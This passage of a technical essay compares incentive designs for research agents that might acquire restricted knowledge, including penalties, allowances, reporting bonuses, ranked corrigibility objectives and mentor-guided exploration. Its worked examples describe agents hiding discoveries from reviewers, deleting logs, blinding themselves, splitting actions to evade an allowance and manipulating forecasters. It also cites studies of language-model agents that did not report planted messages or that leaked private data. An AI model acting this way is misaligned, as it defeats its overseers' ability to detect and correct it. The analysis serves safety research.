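The same could happen with Direct. Suppose that every time the agent acquired restricted knowledge, it also learned a new laboratory technique, and it then gained 6 extra permitted bits. The restricted knowledge produced those bits, but the agent attributes them to the technique, which is permitted. Direct then scores 7 and Near scores 6.6, the same as under weak indifference, so the agent chooses Direct.

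A researcher who had worked on the diagram method replied that such influence may be a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the thing it influences. The mace example supports Armstrong. Another commenter showed that designers could correct for skill as well as opinion, but warned that each further correction makes the AI worse at its job. The equivalent for a research agent would be to stop counting what the technique contributes, which would sacrifice some legitimate science.

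### Using, containing and reporting a discovery

After an agent discovers restricted knowledge by accident, people need intact records and working alarms. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* explains why an indifferent agent can't be relied on to preserve them. An AI that is fully compensated whenever its goals change has no incentive to manipulate the process that changes them, but it has no incentive to preserve that process either. Likewise, an agent indifferent to restricted knowledge won't delete an alarm's log to hide what it found, but it might delete the log to free disk space if doing so gained it even a hundredth of a bit of permitted information.

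Even an agent that was fully indifferent before the discovery may acquire a reason to hide it. Suppose 20 permitted bits remain in the project, and reviewers will stop it if they learn what Near revealed. If the objective freezes the agent's restricted knowledge at its present value, the discovery is already fixed, so reporting it affects only what the reviewers do, and the agent would lose the 20 bits. The designers can remove this motive by using the agent's original knowledge as the baseline, or by treating the reviewers' decision as delicate too.

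Current language-model agents often don't report what they come across, even when they face no penalty for doing so. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026), Guey, Jahangir and colleagues gave four models simulated office tasks and planted messages to another AI in the documents. Some messages were harmful, such as an instruction to cancel a booking and conceal the change. When these were in plain text and nobody had asked for reports, the agents mentioned an incoming message in 36 of 128 sessions and identified it as meant for another AI in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 29 of the 36. When told to report such messages, the agents identified the recipient in 127 of 128 sessions.

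Silence alone doesn't show that an agent understood a message and chose not to mention it. Guey and colleagues used other models to check selected plain-text sessions and found eleven in which the agent had interpreted the message without telling its user. The messages weren't restricted knowledge, and nobody had designed the agents to be indifferent to them. The result still suggests designers shouldn't expect to hear about an accidental discovery unless they ask.

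Even agents that try to contain a discovery have difficulty doing so. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 7,630 sessions in which web-browsing agents had learned something private. In 1,383 of them, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share the information, but it still leaked it in 57% of those sessions. One agent made such a note and then opened the help guide for its user's subscription plan, which revealed the plan to the site. A research agent could similarly reveal a restricted result through its choice of next experiment.

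If an averse agent is penalized for acquiring restricted knowledge, the penalty has already been applied by the time it makes a discovery, so it will use the 8 bits for permitted research as readily as an indifferent agent would. But it is less likely to investigate them further. Suppose a new experiment yields 7 permitted bits and 4 further restricted ones, while running Near again yields 6 permitted bits and no new restricted ones. The indifferent agent chooses the new experiment. At a penalty of 1 per restricted bit, the averse agent scores the new experiment at 3 and Near at 6, so it runs Near again.

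The averse agent's disadvantage is that, until the result is measured, it has a stronger motive to hide the discovery. By hiding it, the agent avoids a penalty of 8λ bits and keeps the 20 bits left in the project, for a total gain of 28 bits when λ is 1 and 52 when λ is 4. Designers who expect accidents despite the penalty therefore have to worry more about detecting them if the agent is averse.

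### Leaving accidents to outside safeguards

A defender of indifference can reply that the agent was never meant to prevent accidents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a similar division of labor. Its AI tries only to predict accurately, and its training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions. When those predictions could affect the events they describe, the design relies mainly on a separate guardrail for safety.

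For a research agent, the guardrail might be a filter between the instrument and the agent. If the filter catches nine out of ten restricted results and lets all the permitted ones through, Near's risk of discovery falls from 10% to 1%, and the risk over ten independent runs falls from 65% to just under 10%. Near is then worth more to the designers than Safe as long as the harm they expect from each restricted bit is below 37.5. Without the filter, that threshold is 3.75.

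These figures assume that the agent isn't looking for results the filter misses. An agent that wanted restricted knowledge could try experiments until it found a kind of result that always got through, and the filter's average success rate would then be a poor guide to how much it blocked. An indifferent agent has no reason to do this, and neither does an averse agent as long as λ exceeds v. The averse agent might even help improve the filter.

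The filter also has to recognize restricted knowledge, which is as hard for it as for any other knowledge measure. Its errors may not be independent. If it misses one restricted result because of a gap in its definition, it will miss every similar result, and an agent working in that field may keep producing them. Even if the errors are independent, a 1% risk per run brings the total risk above 50% by the 69th run, as it did for the delivery robot. To keep the total risk low over a long project, designers have to keep lowering the risk of each run. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each run, the total chance of a discovery never exceeds 19%, however many times the agent runs Near.

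## Designs that mix penalty and indifference

Designs between aversion and indifference could penalize some restricted bits and ignore others, or move the penalty to a different moment. Examples include an allowance, a penalty on the choice, and a duty to report. Nobody appears to have published these three as ways to handle restricted knowledge, although similar rules exist for other kinds of harm. Ranked objectives come from published work on shutdown, and exploration under a mentor comes from published work on dangerous environments.

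### An allowance for small risks

The simplest compromise penalizes only the expected restricted bits above an allowance, say 1 bit per experiment. Near reveals 0.8 bits on average, so it keeps its full score of 6 at any penalty rate λ. Direct exceeds the allowance by 7 bits, so its score falls to 1 − 7λ.

Up to the allowance, the agent behaves like an indifferent one. It has no reason to retreat to Safe or to switch off the channel that might carry a restricted result. Beyond the allowance, the penalty protects against an unknown v almost as well as before. Near scores 6 + 0.8v and Direct scores 1 + 8v − 7λ, so the agent chooses Direct only when

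$$v > \frac{5+7\lambda}{7.2} \approx 0.69 + 0.97\lambda$$

Under plain aversion, the threshold was 0.69 + λ. Designers lose 3% of the protection per unit of λ, but can then raise λ as high as they like without losing Near. In the five-project laboratory, a penalty rate of 10 made the averse agent abandon four risky experiments and left it with 18 permitted bits. With the allowance, it abandoned two and collected 24, but the expected number of restricted bits rose from 0.2 to 1.4.

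The allowance also makes λ easier to set. Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a high rate and lowering it until the agent does what its designers want. They warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. With v at 0.75, plain aversion keeps the agent on Near only at rates between 0.06 and 4.5, so designers who try 10, then 5, then 0 will see it switch from Safe to Direct. With the allowance, any rate above 0.06 works.

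The penalty should grow in proportion to how far the agent exceeds the limit. Unlike a squared penalty, a proportional one can keep the agent within the limit. Each bit over the limit is worth v to the agent and incurs a penalty of λ, so the agent has no reason to seek it once λ exceeds v. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparable result for P3O, a method that provably meets its limit once the penalty coefficient is large enough, though the practical version relies on an approximation.

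If the allowance applies to each experiment separately, the agent can avoid the penalty by splitting Direct into eight small steps that each reveal 1 restricted bit. No step exceeds the allowance, and with v at 0.75 the eight steps together score 7, compared with 6.6 for Near. The allowance must therefore be cumulative.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have built cumulative limits on other costs. Sauté RL, a method surveyed in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that Sauté RL treats all violations as equally bad, so an agent that breaks the limit may learn little about how to do better. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely and removes actions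 that would leave too little.

Suppose a project of 20 experiments has a total allowance of 8 expected restricted bits, with a high penalty rate beyond that. The agent can run Near ten times and Safe ten times, for 90 permitted bits. If it can switch off the restricted channel by giving up 1 permitted bit each time, it runs Near all 20 times, switches the channel off in half of those runs, and collects 110 permitted bits. Self-blinding therefore returns when the allowance is too small for the project.

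An allowance of 8 bits would also cover one run of Direct. An agent with plenty of research ahead won't use it that way, because Near yields 7.5 permitted bits per expected restricted bit and Direct yields only 0.125. But if the allowance resets each January and 8 bits remain before the last experiment of December, an agent with v at 0.75 will run Direct, because it would lose any bits it didn't use.

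*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a total on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action, based on the time left and the circumstances. If designers split 8 bits evenly over ten experiments, the limit is 0.8 bits per experiment, which just allows Near but not Direct. If the agent uses none of the budget before the last experiment, the limit there rises to 8 bits, so designers also need a fixed cap on each experiment. The total must also be smaller than the amount of restricted knowledge that would do serious harm, or the agent can reach that amount in small steps.

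These results depend on the agent's estimates of what each experiment will reveal. If the agent wrongly believes that Near has a 30% chance of revealing the restricted bits, it expects to learn 2.4 of them and switches to Safe at penalty rates above 2.1.

### Charging for the choice

Designers could have an outside forecaster, a person or a separate model, estimate how many restricted bits each experiment will reveal. The agent loses λ times the forecast when it chooses an experiment, and whatever it then learns about the restricted subject scores zero. If the forecasts are accurate, all three experiments score the same as under plain aversion, so the agent still avoids Direct and still gives up Near when λ is above 3.75.

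After choosing Near, an averse agent waiting for the result still has 8λ to lose. If the penalty is applied to the choice instead, the agent has already incurred the loss and can't recover it. Reading the result then adds no penalty, so Good's theorem applies and the agent has no reason to avoid reading it.

The agent may still have other reasons to hide what it finds. When 20 permitted bits remained and reviewers would have stopped the project if they had learned of a discovery, an averse agent with a penalty rate of 4 gained 52 bits by hiding it. If the penalty applied to the agent's choice, the agent would gain 20 bits by hiding the discovery, the same as an indifferent agent.

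The stepwise inaction baseline also applies its penalty when the agent acts, but it uses a model of what would happen next instead of an outsider's forecast. With either method, designers have to decide whether precautions reduce the penalty. If the forecast falls to zero when the agent switches off the restricted channel, the agent switches it off at penalty rates above 1.25, as before. If the forecast doesn't depend on whether the channel is on, the agent leaves it on, but precautions that help don't reduce its penalty.

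The agent now has an incentive to influence the forecast. With λ at 1 and v at 0.75, Near scores 5.8 and Direct scores 7 minus its forecast, so Direct scores higher if the agent can persuade the forecaster that Direct would reveal fewer than 1.2 restricted bits. Even an honest agent can exploit the forecaster's errors. Suppose it can choose among a hundred variants of Direct, and the forecaster is right on average but badly underestimates how many restricted bits a few of them would reveal. The agent picks the variant with the highest score, which will probably be one of those few.

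Correcting the forecaster's errors as they appear makes it more accurate but restores the agent's motive to hide results. Suppose a discovery leads the forecaster to double its estimate for Near, from 0.8 to 1.6 bits per run, and the agent plans ten more runs. At a penalty rate of 1, the revision would add 8 bits to the agent's penalty, as much as a direct penalty for the discovery. Designers can prevent this by holding the forecasts fixed until the project ends, but errors in them will then go uncorrected.

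### A duty to stop and report

Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty term as a sign that the designer should give feedback. An agent could consult people both before running Direct and after an accidental discovery. In this design, permitted bits score 1 and restricted bits score 0, but an agent that comes across restricted knowledge has to stop that line of work and report it.

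An indifferent agent has no reason of its own to comply, so designers might offer a bonus b for each report. Near leads to a report 10% of the time and Direct always does, which gives

$$\text{Near} = 6 + 0.1b, \qquad \text{Direct} = 1 + b$$

Direct is the better option when 0.9b exceeds 5, which means b is above about 5.6. The agent then looks for restricted knowledge in order to report it.

The calculation changes if the agent loses permitted bits by stopping. If it would lose 20 bits, it hides the discovery when the bonus is below 20 and seeks discoveries when the bonus is above about 25.6. No fixed bonus works for a whole project. A bonus of 22 is too small at the start, when the agent might lose 50 bits by stopping, and much too large near the end, when it might lose 2.

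The same difficulty arises with off switches. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for an agent that people can correct. Two of them are that the agent must not stop people from pressing its off switch and that it must not try to get the switch pressed. An agent violates a version of the former if its reporting bonus is too small, and a version of the latter if the bonus is too large.

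Designers can fix both problems by compensating the agent for whatever it loses by stopping and subtracting the expected bonus when it chooses an experiment. The subtraction removes 0.1b from Near and b from Direct, so their scores return to 6 and 1 whatever the size of the bonus. Designers should calculate the compensation only when the discovery occurs. Otherwise the agent could use it as insurance against failed experiments, like the gambling agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*.

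The offset is itself a penalty on the choice of experiment, and calculating it requires a forecast of how likely each experiment is to lead to a report. If b is 10 and the forecast for Direct is only 40%, Direct scores 1 + 10 − 4 = 7 and beats Near. A small bonus is safer. Once the agent gets full compensation for stopping, a bonus of 0.5 is enough to make reporting worthwhile, and Direct scores only 1.5 even with no offset.

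Any bonus also rewards false reports, so reviewers have to check each report, which may expose them to the restricted material. The report could identify the experiment without describing the finding, since the danger is that the information spreads. For language-model agents, a plain instruction may be enough. It nearly always was in the office tasks that Guey and colleagues set, but those agents weren't giving up a discovery they would rather keep using.

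### Ranking safety above science

A penalty rate sets how much permitted knowledge makes up for acquiring restricted knowledge, so the agent will accept any penalty if it can gain enough permitted knowledge. Ranking the objectives prevents this trade, because the agent compares its options on the highest-ranked objective and considers the next one only to break a tie.

Nayebi worked out a scheme of this kind for the off-switch game, in which an assistant can carry out an action at once, wait for a person to approve it, or shut itself down. The scheme ranks five terms:

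1. **Deference.** The assistant scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting down.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if all its messages are true and −1 if any is false.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be met, compared with doing nothing.
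5. **Task reward.** This can be anything between −B and B.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ spaced widely enough that the task can't outweigh safety. For example, the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is, in effect, the smallest impact that counts. If the task reward runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task.

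Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant with these weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and then does the task as well as it can. If the assistant learned the five terms imperfectly, its chance of breaking a safety rule is at most a constant times the size of the errors.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because its proof can work only if the discount factor γ, the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, is below 1/11. The proof requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest possible score for one round. Leaving aside the small task weight, the margins are 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄, 2α₃ − α₄ and at most α₄. For all three to reach some value m, α₂, α₃ and α₄ must each be at least m and α₁ must be at least 2m, so the highest score is at least 5m. Therefore 2γ/(1 − γ)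 must be below one fifth, which gives the limit on γ.

An agent with that discount factor barely looks beyond its next step. The grid-world agents of Cohen and colleagues used 0.99. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but wider gaps also raise the highest possible score, so they can't satisfy this condition. The theorem also guarantees that people will end up at least as well off as if they had shut the assistant down at the start, but only if task reward is at its maximum at every step and there are no errors.

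The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the framework as implementable and proposes ways to estimate each term in a language model, such as using the probability of a stop signal to measure deference. The 2026 workshop version is more cautious, stating that its results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models. Both versions contain proofs but no experiments.

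None of the five terms concerns restricted knowledge, but designers could add one ranked just above the task reward. If the new term is minus the expected number of restricted bits, Safe scores 0 on it, Near scores −0.8 and Direct scores −8, so the agent always chooses Safe. It would do the same if Near yielded a million permitted bits and had a tiny chance of revealing one restricted bit. In effect, the penalty rate is infinite, and the agent avoids every experiment that risks revealing restricted bits.

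The 2026 version suggests a variant of the low-impact term that ignores any impact below a threshold τ. The same change would rescue the term for restricted knowledge:

$$U_K = -\max\{0,\ \text{expected restricted bits} - \tau\}$$

With τ at 1 bit, Safe and Near tie at 0, and the task reward breaks the tie in favor of Near. Direct scores −7 and loses to both, whether v is 0.75 or 20. No amount of instrumental value can make the agent exceed the allowance, as long as the task reward stays within its bounds. The allowance needs a cumulative limit for the same reason as any other.

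Above the threshold, the agent has a very strong incentive to lower the reading on the knowledge measure. Truthfulness outranks that incentive, so the agent won't lie about what it knows. But the truthfulness term covers only the messages the agent sends, so an agent that says nothing about a discovery scores 1 on that term. Nayebi leaves true but misleading statements to the low-impact term. In the 2026 version, the low-impact term can also include a check that the agent's own objectives haven't changed, and designers could add a similar check on the knowledge measure. Tampering with the measure would then count as a worse failure than exceeding the allowance.

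The deference term also helps because the agent waits for a person to approve each experiment, and that person can refuse Direct. This works only if the person can judge what an experiment is likely to reveal.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will eventually try everything. They responded with an agent called Mentee, which usually takes the action it estimates will earn the most reward. When it needs to explore, it lets a mentor choose the action instead of exploring for itself.

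Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its probability of deferring at a given step is

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} w_m\,(q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \cdots + q_{m,m-1}), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Each $q_{m,k}$ is the smaller of $\eta V_{m,k}/m$ and 1. Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers. The information can be about the environment or the mentor's habits. If every q were 1, β would be 1, so β can't exceed 1. If Mentee expects to gain 2 bits from one mentored step and η is 0.1, the m = 1 term alone contributes ½ × 0.2, or a 10% chance of deferring.

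Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They assume in the proofs that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its planning horizon doesn't keep growing over time. The mentor must be trustworthy about the danger in question but doesn't have to be skilled.

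Mentee ran in the same grid of traps where the thoroughly exploring agents failed, with a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed the mentor and the three other agents while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The test favored the design, because a real mentor seldom knows where all the traps are.

In the running example, suppose a human scientist runs Safe half the time and Near half the time, and never runs Direct. The scientist averages 4.5 permitted bits, so Mentee will eventually earn at least that, and it may learn to run Near every time and earn 6. Mentee calculates its expected information from what it thinks the mentor would do, so facts that only Direct would reveal don't make Mentee more likely to explore. This is a form of indifference that doesn't require labeling each bit.

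The scientist may not need to know which facts are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. They think that if the mentor can recognize dangerous actions, it is better to let the mentor veto them and leave the agent otherwise free.

But Mentee is safe only while exploring. Cohen and colleagues warn that it could generalize badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. When some knowledge is restricted, generalizing correctly can also be dangerous. If Mentee correctly works out that Direct would unlock 6 permitted bits, it scores Direct at 7 and runs it, even though the mentor never has. Designers would also have to give Mentee full indifference or a penalty.

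Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier agent, by Kosoy, that takes an action in a given situation only after seeing the mentor take it there. That agent would never run Direct. But the method needs a finite list of possible situations, and Plaut and colleagues point out that a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice.

Their own agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike any it has seen before. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some errors are irreversible. This improves on the general result in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which showed that without further assumptions an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

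The improvement depends on similar situations calling for similar actions, and restricted subjects can violate this, as with checking a security patch and exploiting the same flaw. Learning may also be very slow. The theoretical limit on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the limit on the average shortfall takes 2²², or about 4 million, times as many steps. An actual agent may learn much faster than this worst case, but the guarantee won't help a laboratory that runs a few hundred experiments.

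### The five designs side by side

The table assumes that the allowance is cumulative, that designers offset the reporting bonus, that the ranked term has a threshold, and that Mentee's task reward counts restricted bits as zero.

| Design | Self-blinding | Distorted measurement | Retreat from nearby science | Accidental discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | None until the allowance runs short | Stronger motive once the allowance runs short | None until the allowance runs short | Accepts small risks up to a total |
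| Charge on the choice | None after the choice | Pressure moves to the forecast | Same as aversion: leaves Near above a rate of 3.75 | No penalty to escape by hiding it |
| Duty to stop and report | None if compensation for stopping is accurate | Motive to file false reports | None | Agent reports it but does nothing to prevent it |
| Ranked objectives | Extreme when the agent would exceed the threshold | Extreme above the threshold, unless protecting the measure ranks higher | None below the threshold, complete above it | Accepts small risks; silence counts as truthful |
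| Mentor | None | Same as indifference: gains by passing restricted bits off as permitted | Depends on how cautious the mentor is | Mentor limits the risk during exploration only |
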